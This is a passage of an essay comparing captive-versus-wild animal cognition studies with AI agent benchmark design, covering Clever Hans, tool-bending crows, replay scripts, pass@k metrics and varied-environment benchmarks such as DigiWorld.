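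Before running the experiment, Cauchoix and colleagues noted two possible explanations for equal scores. Captivity might cause little stress and wild birds might have few distractions, so that both groups perform well. Or stress might lower the captive birds' scores about as much as competition and other food lower the wild birds' scores. The researchers doubt that stress played a large part, because participation and performance were high in both settings, but they cannot separate the two explanations with this design.

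### Hyenas and a latched steel box

In spotted hyenas, the difference was in the opposite direction. Benson-Amram, Weldele and Holekamp (2013), in *A comparison of innovative problem-solving abilities between wild and captive spotted hyaenas*, reported that captive hyenas were much more likely than wild ones to solve a new problem. Many of the details are in the dissertation on which the article is based, Benson-Amram's *Experimental Investigations of Cognitive Abilities in a Socially Complex Mammal* (2011).

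A hyena could see and smell raw meat inside a cage-like box of steel bars, but had to slide a bolt sideways before the door would open. Nine of 62 wild hyenas in Kenya (14.5%) opened the box, although many had several chances. Only two of them did so on their first trial. At a research colony in California, 14 of 19 hyenas (73.7%) opened it, all on their first trial.

The captive hyenas also approached the box nearly 100 times faster and tried a wider range of actions, such as biting, flipping and pushing it. Benson-Amram and Holekamp (2012), in *Innovative problem solving by wild spotted hyenas*, found that these traits mattered within the wild group too. Wild hyenas that touched the box sooner, or tried more kinds of action on their first encounter, were more likely to solve it eventually.

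Once a hyena had opened the box, though, captivity made no detectable difference to how quickly it improved. This comparison includes only hyenas that succeeded, so the wild animals in it were an unusual minority. The jay comparison has the same limitation.

The test conditions differed considerably. A captive hyena was alone with the box in an enclosure for up to 30 minutes and had not eaten for 24 hours. A wild hyena could leave at any time, and in 329 of the 417 wild trials another hyena was nearby. Eleven captive hyenas had also watched another animal open the box before their own trials. They did not do significantly better than the rest, but a comparison among 19 animals could easily miss a moderate benefit. Even so, a gap of nearly 60 percentage points is too large for sampling error alone to explain.

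There is less evidence on the kea, a parrot from the mountains of New Zealand. In a tube-removal task listed by McCune and colleagues, kea that had spent most of their lives in captivity did better than wild ones, but nobody had tested the difference statistically.

### Curiosity in monkeys and orangutans

A hyena has to approach a puzzle box before it can open it, so researchers have also studied curiosity without setting a puzzle. Forss and colleagues gave vervet monkeys eight kinds of unfamiliar item, including popcorn, seashells, toy cars and tinned sardines. They tested two captive groups at a South African sanctuary, four wild groups that were used to researchers, and one wild group that fled from people. They filmed the last group with motion-triggered cameras and the others in person.

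The captive monkeys came within a metre of the items most often, followed by the wild monkeys used to researchers and then the group that avoided people. Forss and colleagues also measured how accustomed six of the groups were to humans by counting how many monkeys approached an unfamiliar man dressed in black. Groups that approached him more readily also handled the new items more, but did not come close to them significantly more often.

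*Wild and zoo-housed orangutans differ in how they explore objects* (Laumer, Kansal and colleagues, 2025) compares 6,478 episodes of everyday object exploration by 33 wild orangutans in Sumatra with 6,640 by 24 orangutans in four European zoos. The zoo orangutans explored more often and used more kinds of action, 123 compared with 63 in the wild. They also used more actions per episode when handling natural objects found in both places, so the greater variety of objects in zoos cannot fully explain the difference.

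Other measures barely differed. A typical episode lasted 30 seconds in both settings, and the actions seen in both first appeared at similar ages in young orangutans. Laumer and colleagues conclude that the species can explore more than it normally does in the wild. They did not test whether more exploration improves problem-solving.

### Fear, free time and stress

Many animals avoid new things, which is called neophobia, and captivity may reduce this by making people and their objects familiar. The hyena results fit this account. Captive hyenas had lived around metal objects from birth, and the adults approached the box faster than the juveniles, whereas wild juveniles were bolder than wild adults. However, only three captive juveniles took part. Benson-Amram also cites an experiment in which about a third of wild vervets with frequent access to human buildings solved a food puzzle, compared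 with 2 of 30 without it.

Familiarity with humans may affect how much an animal explores in general, not just how it responds to particular materials. In the study by Forss and colleagues, the groups most accustomed to humans also explored the seashells more, although these were natural objects. But only one group in the study avoided people, and the monkeys that knew the researchers may have associated them with food or safety.

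Another explanation is that captive animals have more spare time and energy because they do not have to find food or avoid predators. Forss and colleagues argue against this for vervets, since both kinds of wild group faced similar demands but behaved differently. Benson-Amram tested it in hyenas by counting only successes in the first five minutes, roughly the average time wild hyenas worked on the box in their first trial. The captive animals still did much better. Social rank, which determines a wild hyena's access to food, did not predict success, although this is a weak test because only nine animals succeeded. She could not rule out that captive hyenas concentrated better because they had fewer distractions.

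Free time explains the orangutan results better than fear does. Laumer and colleagues recorded exploration mainly of familiar objects, so fear of novelty cannot explain the difference between wild and zoo orangutans. Wild orangutans also almost stopped exploring at around eight years old, when they stop suckling and have to feed themselves, while zoo orangutans of that age went on exploring. Zoo orangutans also spend more time on the ground, which leaves both hands free.

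These findings are compatible, because fear should affect how animals respond to strange objects and free time should affect how much they handle familiar ones. Years of handling varied objects might also teach an animal actions it can use on a new problem, and removing its fear on the day of the test would not teach it those actions.

Stress would usually have the opposite effect. A wild animal brought into an aviary may take days or weeks to recover from capture. McCune and colleagues waited until their jays ate, hid food and preened normally, but they suspect the birds were still watchful. Cauchoix and colleagues point out that withholding food can raise performance above its natural range, or lower it in tasks that require an animal to hold back a habitual response.

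### No constant direction

| Species and task | Wild and captive subjects | Time in captivity | Which did better or explored more | No clear difference in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican jay, log with doors | 7 and 10 birds | Up to 3 weeks | Wild | Speed of repeating a solution |
| Great tit, reversal learning | 34 and 29 visitors | About 3 weeks | Neither | First reversal, learning curves |
| Spotted hyena, latched box | 62 and 19 animals | From birth | Captive | Learning after first success |
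| Vervet monkey, unfamiliar items | 5 and 2 groups | Mostly from infancy | Captive | Approaches, after adjusting for habituation to humans |
| Orangutan, everyday exploration | 33 and 24 animals | Zoo residents | Captive | Length of episodes, age at first use of shared actions |

The direction of the difference between captive and wild animals varies with the species and task, so a simple correction, such as adding ten points to every captive animal's score, would not predict how its wild relatives would do. The studies also differed in species, task and reward, so the table's apparent pattern, in which brief captivity hinders animals or has no effect while lifelong captivity helps, may not be due to the length of captivity. McCune and colleagues' review includes an earlier exception in which briefly captive tits outperformed wild ones at pulling levers, although the two groups had different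 versions of the task.

The setting may affect whether and how an animal tackles a problem more than how it learns from success. Captive jays were slower to find a solution and captive hyenas were more likely to find one, yet neither study detected a difference in learning after the first success. The great tits' learning curves also matched. Forss and colleagues cite similar work on Goffin's cockatoos, in which laboratory-raised and wild-caught birds differed mainly in their willingness to take part, not in their rate of finding solutions. But the evidence that learning transfers between settings consists mostly of non-significant differences in small samples, and the orangutan results suggest that long captivity can also change the actions available to an animal.

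A captive result may be informative even when it does not describe wild behaviour. In Discover's *Captive Animals Act Smarter*, Benson-Amram suggests that captive animals may be better subjects for finding a species' maximum abilities, but that scientists studying what it can do in the wild have to consider the dangers there. The 14 successful captive hyenas show that members of the species can learn to slide the bolt, although a hyena in Kenya might not stay near a strange steel box long enough to do it.

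These studies are also weaker evidence about captivity in general than one might assume from the number of animals. All 19 captive hyenas lived in one colony, and the captive vervets lived at one sanctuary. Colonies differ in space, objects and how keepers treat the animals, so testing more animals from the same colony would not show whether the results hold in other colonies.

Cauchoix and colleagues recommend testing the same individuals in captivity and in the wild, which would remove differences between groups of animals. But a jay that had learned to open the four doors in an aviary would remember how on its own territory, so researchers would need to test half the birds in the wild first or use different puzzles of equal difficulty.

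## Criticisms of animal laboratories applied to AI test suites

Researchers have rarely given the same task to both wild and captive members of a species. Critics of animal laboratories have therefore focused mostly on how the experiments work: which animals take part, what they must do to operate the apparatus, which cues they can detect, and what the experimenter removes. The same questions apply to AI benchmarks, although some of the criticisms depend on facts about animals that do not hold for software.

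### Captive apes and free-living children

Psychologists looking for uniquely human abilities often give chimpanzees and young children the same problem. Boesch (2007), who had studied wild chimpanzees in Ivory Coast, objected in *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?* that psychologists rarely tested the two species under the same conditions. The children usually lived with their families, while the apes lived in captivity, often in deprived social groups. The children's examiner was a member of their own species in the same room, while the apes' examiner was a human behind a barrier. Young children often had a parent beside them, but experimenters separated young apes from their mothers. The tasks and materials were also human ones.

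Boesch found 23 direct comparisons in leading journals over ten years, all between captive chimpanzees and free-living children. A breakdown calculated from his totals shows that the conclusions varied with the procedure.

| Procedure | Studies | Studies concluding that humans did better |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier for chimpanzees only, parent present for children | 10 | 10 |
| Barrier for chimpanzees only, no parent | 6 | 3 |
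| Parent present for children, no such barrier | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 |

The pattern does not prove that barriers and absent parents caused the apes' lower scores. Researchers may be more likely to seat a parent beside a very young child, for example, and may give very young children different problems than they give older children.

Boesch also argued that upbringing shapes the abilities themselves. Chimpanzees raised in isolation failed to recognise themselves in a mirror, while those with richer social lives succeeded. Children also vary on the false-belief test, in which they have to predict where someone will look for an object that was moved while that person was away. Most Western middle-class children pass by four, but in some societies most children pass only at seven or nine. In *Mothers, environment, and ontogeny affect cognition*, Boesch (2020) later made the same objection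 to an influential book about seven captive chimpanzees, whose living conditions he considered too unusual to support conclusions about the species.

In *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons*, Tomasello and Call (2008) rejected most of these criticisms. They argued that experimenters control for most of the procedural differences, such as the species of the examiner. They saw no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and some evidence that they have more, especially if humans raised them. They also knew of no evidence that Western middle-class children differ from other children in basic abilities at very early ages.

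The second of these replies is plausible, given that the captive hyenas outperformed wild ones. But if apes raised by humans have more skills, then upbringing affects the score, which was Boesch's more general point. The reply is a better argument that captivity need not harm an ape than that any captive ape can represent its species.

*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) reviews nine studies that had reported a human advantage over apes. In all nine, only the apes were tested in cages. The original researchers had recruited the children mainly through advertisements and tested whichever captive apes were available. The apes' and children's ages overlapped in only one study. Several studies concerned pointing, which children see every day but most of the apes had rarely seen. In one of these, the eight apes scored lower on average than the children, but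 the two apes that had grown up among people performed about as well as the children.

A difference between species can disappear when researchers match a single test condition. One research team placed toys less than two metres from infants and food six metres from apes. About half the infants pointed from where they were, whereas all the apes moved closer before gesturing. Leavens and his colleagues then presented food to 166 other chimpanzees at roughly the infants' distance, and about half of them communicated from a distance. This shows that the difference in distance could explain the original result. It does not show that the species are equal, because the study was observational and differed from the original in other ways.

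An AI agent's training corresponds to upbringing, and the harness is part of the test room. If a company has trained its model on the exact commands the harness offers, the model could outperform a rival because it is more skilled or because it is more familiar with the commands. The children's lead in the pointing studies could have either explanation too. Comparing agents with people is even harder, because a programmer who repairs the date function in an ordinary job knows the project's history and can ask a colleague about it.

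The analogy is weaker for the effects of confinement. An ape grows up in captivity, which can change what it is able to do. Testing an agent with fixed weights in a container doesn't change those weights, so the container can prevent the agent from showing an ability but can't impair the ability itself. Training is the exception, because an agent such as agent B might learn from constant resets never to build tools and would then carry that habit into regular use.

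### Easily caught animals and easily stored tasks

Like an ape colony, a sample of wild animals may be unrepresentative. In *How STRANGE are your study animals?*, Webster and Rutz (2020) give the example of pumpkinseed sunfish. Fish that had swum into funnel traps started eating in the laboratory sooner than fish caught in less selective nets. An experimenter who used only the traps would overestimate how readily the species adjusts to a tank.

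Webster and Rutz group such influences under the acronym STRANGE: Social background, Trappability and self-selection, Rearing history, Acclimation and habituation, Natural changes in responsiveness, Genetic make-up, and Experience. They ask researchers to consider whether their subjects differ in any of these respects from the population they want to draw conclusions about. Researchers should then design the study to reduce the bias, declare what remains and discuss it in the published article. Some fixes take almost no effort. For example, there are anecdotal reports that crows reluctant to approach a task on the floor will readily use it when it is raised a metre.

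The journal *Ethology* adopted the framework, as The Scientist reported, and asks authors to assess their animals for such biases. Webster and Rutz suspect the problem is widespread but acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how often published samples are biased. Farrar and Ostojić, in *It's not just the animals that are STRANGE*, agree that biased sampling probably contributes a great deal to results that fail to replicate or generalise. But they argue that guiding decisions in animal research requires a more comprehensive and cautious approach.

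AI benchmarks show that bias can come from the choice of tasks as well as the choice of subjects. An evaluator who wants to know about one model can test that model without sampling from a population, but still has to sample tasks, and some tasks are easier to collect than others, just as some animals are easier to catch. *SWE-rebench V2* discards tasks with unstable results, and most of the automatic builds for SWE-Compass failed at first. There are good reasons to require working, repeatable environments in both cases. But a designer who kept only the projects that built easily would collect tidy, self-contained software and leave out programs that depend on a company's old database or a colleague's undocumented script. A benchmark could contain thousands of such tasks and still provide little evidence about how a model would perform on the excluded programs.

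Webster and Rutz also ask for information about animals that did not take part. Benchmark designers could publish similar information about the tasks they rejected, including how many failed to build and which kinds of software they came from. This is easier for designers than for biologists, because rejected repositories remain available to study, while animals that avoid capture often do not.

### A container that distracts the dog

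An experiment can also fail because the apparatus measures the wrong thing, even if the animal is representative. Object permanence is the knowledge that an object still exists when it is out of sight. In a common test of it, the experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and shows the animal the empty container. An animal that can follow the hidden movement should then look behind the screen.

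Dogs often fail tasks in which a reward is moved out of sight inside a container. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, explain that researchers first took this as a lack of object permanence, but that dogs track the container instead of the reward. Müller, Riemer and colleagues (2014), in *The use of a displacement device negatively affects the performance of dogs*, found that using a device to move the object made dogs do worse even when they could see the object move, which poor memory for hidden movement can't explain. Zentall and Pattison (2016), in *Now You See It, Now You Don’t*, report other evidence that dogs have object permanence, including experiments that show an animal an unexpected event.

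Some early experimenters reported that dogs could solve the hidden version of this test, but later ones found that the dogs might have used the container's final position or the experimenter's location as a clue. The same equipment can therefore make an animal look more or less capable depending on the arrangement.

Voudouris and colleagues compare the dogs' container with tokenisation, the step that divides text into the units a language model processes. These units are often several characters long, and a common number such as 100 may be a single unit. Tokenisation may therefore split a sum such as 100100100 + 999999 into pieces that don't line up with the columns a person would add. Models make many errors on such sums, but their accuracy rises greatly when researchers reduce this misalignment, so the errors are poor evidence that the models can't do arithmetic.

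However, the tokeniser is part of the model and affects it wherever it is used, unlike the experimenter's container, which a dog in a park does not have to deal with. The model may also get the sum wrong when a customer types it in its ordinary form. Correcting for tokenisation gives a better estimate of what the model can compute, but the uncorrected score may better predict what the customer will receive.

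An agent may be able to remove this obstacle itself by writing a two-line program to do the addition. A harness that lets the agent do this tests a different system from one that forbids it. If the program remains available, the agent may never again face the problem that the original test measured.

### Clever Hans

In the early twentieth century a horse called Hans became famous in Germany for answering arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. His owner believed the horse was calculating. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans did badly when he could not see the questioner or when the questioner did not know the answer. Questioners had been giving tiny, involuntary signals as the taps approached the right number, and Hans had learned to respond to them.

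Hans's skill was in reading people. Voudouris and colleagues see a similar error in claims that image-recognition programs see objects as humans do. Such programs can match or exceed human accuracy on ordinary photographs but then fail when someone alters the images in ways people can't see. They often rely on superficial features, such as texture, that help identify objects in the original test but are unreliable elsewhere.

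A coding benchmark can contain an unintended cue. For example, the designer of the date-function task might leave a later version of the project in the stored image. An agent that finds that version can copy the repair, and its passing score is then no evidence that it could have found the fault itself.

Repeated runs do not reveal this mistake, because every reset restores the cue along with the fault. Suppose 12 of 100 tasks contain such a cue, and an agent always passes those but passes the other tasks only half the time. Its expected score is 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 56%. Running every task a thousand times would estimate that 56% very precisely, but the agent achieves only 50% without the cues. To detect the difference, the evaluator has to change the environment, as Pfungst changed the questioner.

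An animal may also find a solution that requires no cue from the experimenter. *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations* (Rane et al., 2025) describes a 1967 experiment in which chimpanzees saw a picture and then had to choose the matching one from several. They were right more than 90% of the time, but further controls showed that they had memorised 17 separate rules about which picture to choose in which situation, rather than learning to match. In a later experiment, pigeons trained on 24 pictures memorised the answers, while those trained on up to 768 learned the general rule.

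This finding is a reason for caution about benchmarks that reuse a small set of stored tasks, particularly if developers also use them to improve their models. Evaluators have better ways to investigate than Pfungst had. They can search the files for the cue and delete it, then rerun the same model with no memory of the first run, whereas Hans remembered his earlier sessions.

### A crow's hook and a spider's web

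In 2002 a captive New Caledonian crow called Betty bent a straight piece of garden wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a well. Biologists knew that wild crows of her species made hooked tools from forked twigs, but nobody had reported that the birds bent the twigs. Betty seemed to have invented a solution to a new problem, and her hook became a textbook example of animal intelligence.

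In *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (2016), Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues reinterpreted the case after watching 18 wild-caught crows make 85 hooked tools from plant stems. Ten of the crows bent the shafts deliberately. Most held the stem underfoot and pulled it with their bill, but one wedged it into a hole and pulled it sideways, as Betty had done with the wire. The researchers later saw bending in the wild too. Betty had been caught young, so she may have been following a routine her species already used.

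Rutz and colleagues do not claim that Betty understood nothing. In a later experiment she worked out how to bend aluminium strips over several trials, and she could straighten a tool that was too curved. They think a simple control task, in which the wire did not need bending, would have helped to interpret the original result. If Betty had bent the wire anyway, habit would have been the likelier explanation.

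The same control would work for an agent that writes a small script before it starts a repair. The agent may write the script in response to this problem, or it may write one every time because its training data contained many such scripts. An evaluator could add tasks where a script is useless and see whether the agent still writes one. Knowing what the agent builds in regular use would also help, just as the field observations helped with Betty. For predicting success, though, it may not matter whether the script was a new idea, since an unoriginal tool can save as much time as an original one.

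Betty's case concerns how to interpret something an animal makes. Orb-weaving spiders raise the question of what an experimenter can still test after taking it away. An orb-weaver detects prey through vibrations in its web, and the tension of the threads affects which vibrations reach it. By tightening some threads, the spider can make itself more responsive to prey in that part of the web. Some biologists therefore count the web as part of the spider's cognition, an idea related to the extended-mind view of people and their tools. Others would call the web a sensory aid. Either way, a spider in a bare dish has lost much of what it uses to find food, so its behaviour there would be a poor guide to how well it hunts.

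Deleting an agent's notes and search tools between tasks has an effect similar to taking away a spider's web, if the agent normally relies on them. But spiders' web-building evolved over millions of years, and nearly every web of a given species does the same job. An agent's notes might be useful, useless or wrong, so evaluators can't assume they are part of the agent's competence just because the agent made them.

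### Niche construction and its critics

Spiders' webs and beavers' dams are also examples of niche construction, in which organisms change their own or each other's environment and so the conditions they later face. A beaver's dam creates a pond that affects which beavers survive and may still be there for the builder's offspring. Supporters of the idea call this ecological inheritance, because the young receive an altered place to live as well as their parents' genes. They want biologists to treat niche construction as an evolutionary process in its own right, alongside natural selection.

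Sceptics accept the facts about beavers but see no need for a new category of cause. Darwin wrote a book on how earthworms transform soil, and ordinary evolutionary theory already allows organisms to affect the conditions of their own selection. If some beavers build better dams and leave more young as a result, natural selection has favoured dam-building, much as it might favour sharper teeth. Sceptics also complain that the term "construction" is too broad. Every organism alters its surroundings by breathing and leaving waste, so a theory that counts all such effects as construction doesn't explain why only some of them matter for evolution.

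Supporters reply that a theory can allow for such effects and still lead researchers to neglect them. If biologists habitually treat the environment as fixed, they will rarely measure how organisms change it.

The outcome of this dispute has limited bearing on AI testing because both sides agree that organisms change the conditions they later face. The case against resetting an agent's environment requires only that agents do the same. In the usual mathematical description of an agent, its actions can already affect later states, so evaluators don't need a new theory of agency before they run a longer test. The sceptics' complaint about breadth also applies to agents. An agent that leaves a thousand temporary files has altered its surroundings, but the files matter only if they affect later tasks.

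The biological analogy also fails for inheritance. A dam benefits or harms whoever lives near it, and its evolutionary effects take generations. In contrast, an agent can give its tool to thousands of others within a minute, or a company can copy the tool into every new container. People largely decide whether the change persists.

### How AI researchers have used animal methods

Rane and colleagues set out five principles for testing language models. Researchers should vary the test materials and design controls as if they were trying to refute their own explanation. They should study how a subject fails and keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about its causes. They should also give the subject a fair chance to take part, for example by reducing an animal's fear or writing a clearer prompt for a model.

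The word "functional" lets biologists describe what a behaviour does without claiming to know its cause. Adult meerkats bring injured prey to their pups, and do so less as the pups grow. Biologists may call this "functional" teaching because it serves the purpose of teaching, without claiming that the adults know what the pups have learned. Rane and colleagues suggest similar wording for AI models. Researchers could say that a model that passes tests about other people's beliefs has a "functional" theory of mind until they learn how it produces its answers.

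They applied the principles to transitive inference, the ability to conclude that A is bigger than C from the facts that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, answered simple three-item questions perfectly. The researchers then gave it six ordered pairs linking seven items and asked about all possible combinations. Accuracy was 97% when the items were animals in their real order of size and 92% when they were random strings of characters. It fell to 78% when the animals were in reverse order, so that the prompt contradicted what the model would have learned about their sizes.

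Like humans, pigeons and monkeys, GPT-4o was more accurate on items that were far apart in the order than on items that were close together, which a single overall score would not have shown.

The last experiment used a procedure designed for animals without language. Seven unrelated words had a hidden order, and on each trial GPT-4o chose between two neighbouring words and was told whether its choice was correct. It learned each pair within three to five trials. After 60 training trials, the researchers tested it on new pairs, such as the second and sixth words. It chose correctly 40% of the time. The researchers treated this as roughly chance and concluded that GPT-4o had no general ability to make transitive inferences.

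That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. If B beats C and C beats D, it does not follow that B beats D. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock beats scissors and scissors beat paper, but rock loses to paper. A series of rewarded choices does not imply an order the way the phrase "bigger than" does. GPT-4o may have been unable to combine the pairs, or the task may not have indicated that they formed a ranking. Telling the model that the words had a hidden ranking would help to separate these explanations, and would apply the fifth principle to the case study itself. The result also concerns one older model, so newer ones might behave differently.

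Rane and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think comparing language models with animals is pointless because the models depend so heavily on text and computing power. They answer that animal research already deals with minds as different as those of wasps and apes, and that its value lies in its experimental methods. They concede that these methods may be less informative about models than they hope.

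The Animal-AI Environment is a simulated three-dimensional walled arena in which an artificial agent searches for food among ramps, tunnels, barriers and boxes. Its testbed contains 900 tasks, many adapted from animal experiments, including tests of object permanence. The designers copied the enclosed arena from animal laboratories so that researchers could control what the agent sees and compare its behaviour with that of animals on similar problems. Researchers can also change the colour, size or position of an object to test whether the agent has learned about food or about one particular arrangement.

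Neither project tests an agent that makes lasting changes to its surroundings. In the trial-based experiment, GPT-4o's conversation grew longer with every choice, but its choices could not alter the words or the hidden order. In the Animal-AI arena, an agent can change the scene during a run by pushing a box out of its way, but the next task still starts from the arrangement its designer specified. Varying 900 starting arrangements can show how well an agent copes with unfamiliar scenes, but not how well it copes with scenes it has created itself.

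### Copies, resets and training data

Some differences between agents and animals make the criticisms easier to answer. An evaluator can copy an agent and give one copy a clean workspace and the other a workspace full of old notes. Both copies have the same weights, so a difference in their average scores can't come from upbringing, boldness or age. Neither copy remembers the other's test, whereas a jay tested in both conditions would remember the first. The objections that Boesch and Leavens raised about comparing unlike groups are therefore much weaker when the evaluator tests copies of one agent.

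Uncontrolled comparisons are harder to excuse in AI evaluation than in animal research. A biologist with ten captive jays may be unable to test ten more under other conditions, but an evaluator with a working test harness can often change one file and run the benchmark again. The main limits are computing costs and the work of building each variant.

Running one model a thousand times on one set of tasks is more like testing one animal a thousand times than testing a thousand animals. Researchers learn a great deal about that model and those tasks, but little about another model or a messier repository.

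The criticism about removing what the subject makes applies more strongly to benchmarks, because a full reset also erases the agent's memory of making it. Animal laboratories have rarely been able to erase a subject's past so completely. If an experimenter had taken Betty's hook away, she could still have remembered how she made it.

The complaint that a test is unnatural is weaker for AI agents because they have no wild population. Boesch could compare captive chimpanzees with chimpanzees living in the forests where the species evolved. An agent that repairs code for a bank is no more natural than one that runs in a test container, so evaluators can't use a natural habitat to decide which conditions are right. They can still ask Webster and Rutz's question about the population they want to draw conclusions about, provided they name it, for example as repairs to one bank's software over the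 next six months.

Prior exposure makes the criticism considerably stronger for AI models. Hans had to read a questioner's body during the test, whereas a model may have been trained on the answer months earlier, in public text or code. Webster and Rutz ask laboratories to keep better records of the experiments that long-lived animals have already been in. The equivalent record for a model would cover a vast quantity of training data, which outside evaluators usually can't inspect.

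A model can't have memorised the answers to tasks written after its training finished, but it may still have learned habits that suit the test format. For example, an agent trained on thousands of tasks that end in a reset may have learned that cleaning up is a waste of time. A new task that also ends in a reset would not expose this habit, because cleaning up would be equally useless there. To detect it, the evaluator has to leave the agent's changes in place and give the agent more work in the same environment.

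## Experiments that vary the environment around an AI agent

Oskar Pfungst changed the conditions under which Clever Hans was questioned and found out how the horse got his answers. Several research groups have since varied the conditions around AI agents. One group, at Meta, started with an agent that could not see what it was doing.

### A script that never sees the screen

Computer-use agents operate software by looking at the screen and then clicking, tapping or typing. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) let a leading model attempt each task in a benchmark and saved its actions from a successful attempt. A script of about one megabyte then replayed those actions in order. It received no screenshots, so it could not react if a button had moved or a window had failed to open.

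The experiments used two existing benchmarks: OSWorld, which has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software, and MobileWorld, which has 201 tasks on an Android phone. Both give each task a single stored starting state. The researchers also used their own benchmark, DigiWorld, in which the starting states vary.

| Benchmark | Source model | Source model's score | Script's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
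| MobileWorld | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The script leads by about two tasks on OSWorld, which is practically a tie. On MobileWorld, it leads by about eight of the 96 tasks the researchers used. They left out the other 105, mostly because those tasks needed outside services or ran on server software that was unstable on their machines. A replay is probably most likely to fail on tasks like these, so the script might do worse on the full benchmark.

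On DigiWorld the script succeeded only at simple navigation, such as logging out, where the right button is always in the same place.

The replay shows that a score on a fixed benchmark can't distinguish an agent that reads the screen from one that already has the answer. It does not show that Claude or Gemini had memorised anything, since the source model first had to find the actions, with the screen to guide it. D'Oro and colleagues go further and conclude that static benchmarks largely measure whether the correct sequence is known. That would be true of the models themselves only if they had seen the sequences during training, which the experiment did not test.

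### Why the script can beat its source

Let p_i be the probability that the source model solves task i in one attempt. If the model makes k independent attempts, it fails all of them with probability (1 − p_i)^k, so the script has a success to replay with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)^k. In a deterministic environment, the same actions from the same starting state always have the same result, which means a stored success works every time. Over N tasks, the script's expected score is therefore

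(1/N) Σ_{i=1}^{N} [1 − (1 − p_i)^k].

This is also the formula for the source model's pass@k, the expected share of tasks that it solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a model solves a task 30% of the time. The chance that it fails eight times in a row is 0.7^8, or about 6%, so the script has about a 94% chance of storing a success. Once it has, the script solves the task every time, while the model still fails 70% of the time.

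The script's gain depends on how the model's failures are spread across tasks. If the model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt, eight attempts per task raise the script's expected score to 94%. If the model always solves the same 30% of tasks and never solves the others, the script's score stays at 30% however many attempts it makes. A script can approach a perfect score only if the model has some chance of solving every task.

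Real benchmarks are not perfectly deterministic. Some MobileWorld tasks, for instance, need live internet access, and D'Oro and colleagues attribute small mismatches between original and replayed results to unreliable test environments.

### The best of several attempts

Researchers designed pass@k for models that write short programs. A programmer can ask for eight candidate programs, test each in isolation and keep one that works. The failures use some computing time but don't change the problem. D'Oro and colleagues object to using the same measure for computer-use agents, because an agent's attempt changes the application.

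Consider an agent that has to send $50 to Alice. On each attempt it succeeds with probability 30%, gives up harmlessly with probability 50%, and sends the money to the wrong person with probability 20%. If the account resets after every attempt, pass@8 is 94%. With a real account, the probability that the agent pays Alice before it pays anyone else is

0.3 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5² + … + 0.5⁷) ≈ 60%.

In nearly all the remaining cases, a stranger has Alice's money. Even the 60% figure holds only if someone notices the correct payment and stops the agent from making it again.

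The resets make pass@8 well defined, but it applies to an owner who can undo every mistake and recognise the successful attempt. Most owners would learn more from the single-attempt rate of 30%. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a customer-service benchmark, measures consistency with pass^k, which usually means the probability that all k attempts succeed. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time has a pass@8 of almost 100% and a pass^8 of 43%.

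### Several correct actions on one screen

A fixed starting state can reward an agent for knowing one path, and some phone benchmarks accept only one path. They pair each recorded screenshot with a single correct action, and the agent fails the task if it chooses any other action. Im, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *MobiBench*, had annotators list every reasonable action for 4,173 such screenshots from 508 tasks, and found an average of 2.95 valid actions per step. Someone booking a flight, for example, might tap the search button, type a destination or choose a shortcut to suggested trips.

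To see how much this matters, they scored one agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, in different ways on tasks from the AndroidWorld benchmark. Human judges who watched the agent work on a running phone system passed 32.27% of its attempts. Its score against the single-path recording was 16.18%, about half as high.

Small differences at each step can add up to a gap of this size. Tasks in this set averaged about nine steps. If an agent always acts correctly but picks the recorded action only 93% of the time, it stays on the recorded path for nine steps with probability 0.93^9, or 52%. The test would count almost half of the agent's successful attempts as failures.

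MobiBench accepts any of the listed actions and gave the same agent 33.97%, close to the human judgement. However, it always takes the next screenshot from the original recording and rewrites the agent's history to match, so an agent that chooses a valid but longer route is put back on the short one at the next step. Im and colleagues think this explains why MobiBench scored the agent far too high on screens with many elements, giving it 47.91% when human judges gave it 17.36%. MobiBench also can't test whether an agent recovers from a mistake, because the agent's actions never affect what it sees next.

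### DigiWorld's starting states

DigiWorld runs real software, so its agents do see the results of their actions. It consists of 15 Android apps built by D'Oro and colleagues, including a banking app, a music player and a flight-booking service. Each of its 387 scenarios is a template, such as sending a certain amount to a certain person. The researchers can vary the details of the request, the data already in the app (such as whether the user has three contacts or fifty), the app's colours and fonts, and the screen on which the agent starts. There are more than 3.2 million valid combinations.

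Many random combinations would make no sense, so automated checks remove them in advance. One check confirms that names and account numbers match existing records. Another removes impossible tasks, such as a transfer larger than the balance, and a third removes tasks that are complete at the start. After each attempt, a grader compares the app's database with its initial contents.

D'Oro and colleagues estimated the effect of each kind of variation by comparing pairs of configurations that differed in only one respect. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate shifted by an average of 16 percentage points, up or down, when only the visual theme differed. The shift was 19 points for the details of the request and 14 for the starting screen.

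These figures probably exaggerate the effects. The average ignores the direction of each shift, so random variation adds to it instead of cancelling out. If an agent had the same 50% success rate under two themes and made 20 attempts with each, the two measured rates would differ by about 13 points on average. Chance would produce smaller differences on tasks that the agent nearly always passes or fails. The collapse of the replay script is stronger evidence that the starting state matters, although it comes from an agent that could not adapt.

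Varied environments also make it harder to estimate a score's precision. The usual standard error is zero when an agent fails every attempt, even though a few failures don't prove that success is impossible. In simulations based on DigiWorld results, 95% intervals calculated this way from three attempts contained the true success rate only 25% of the time. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which stays wide when there are few attempts. If an agent fails all three attempts, the interval runs from 0 to about 56%.

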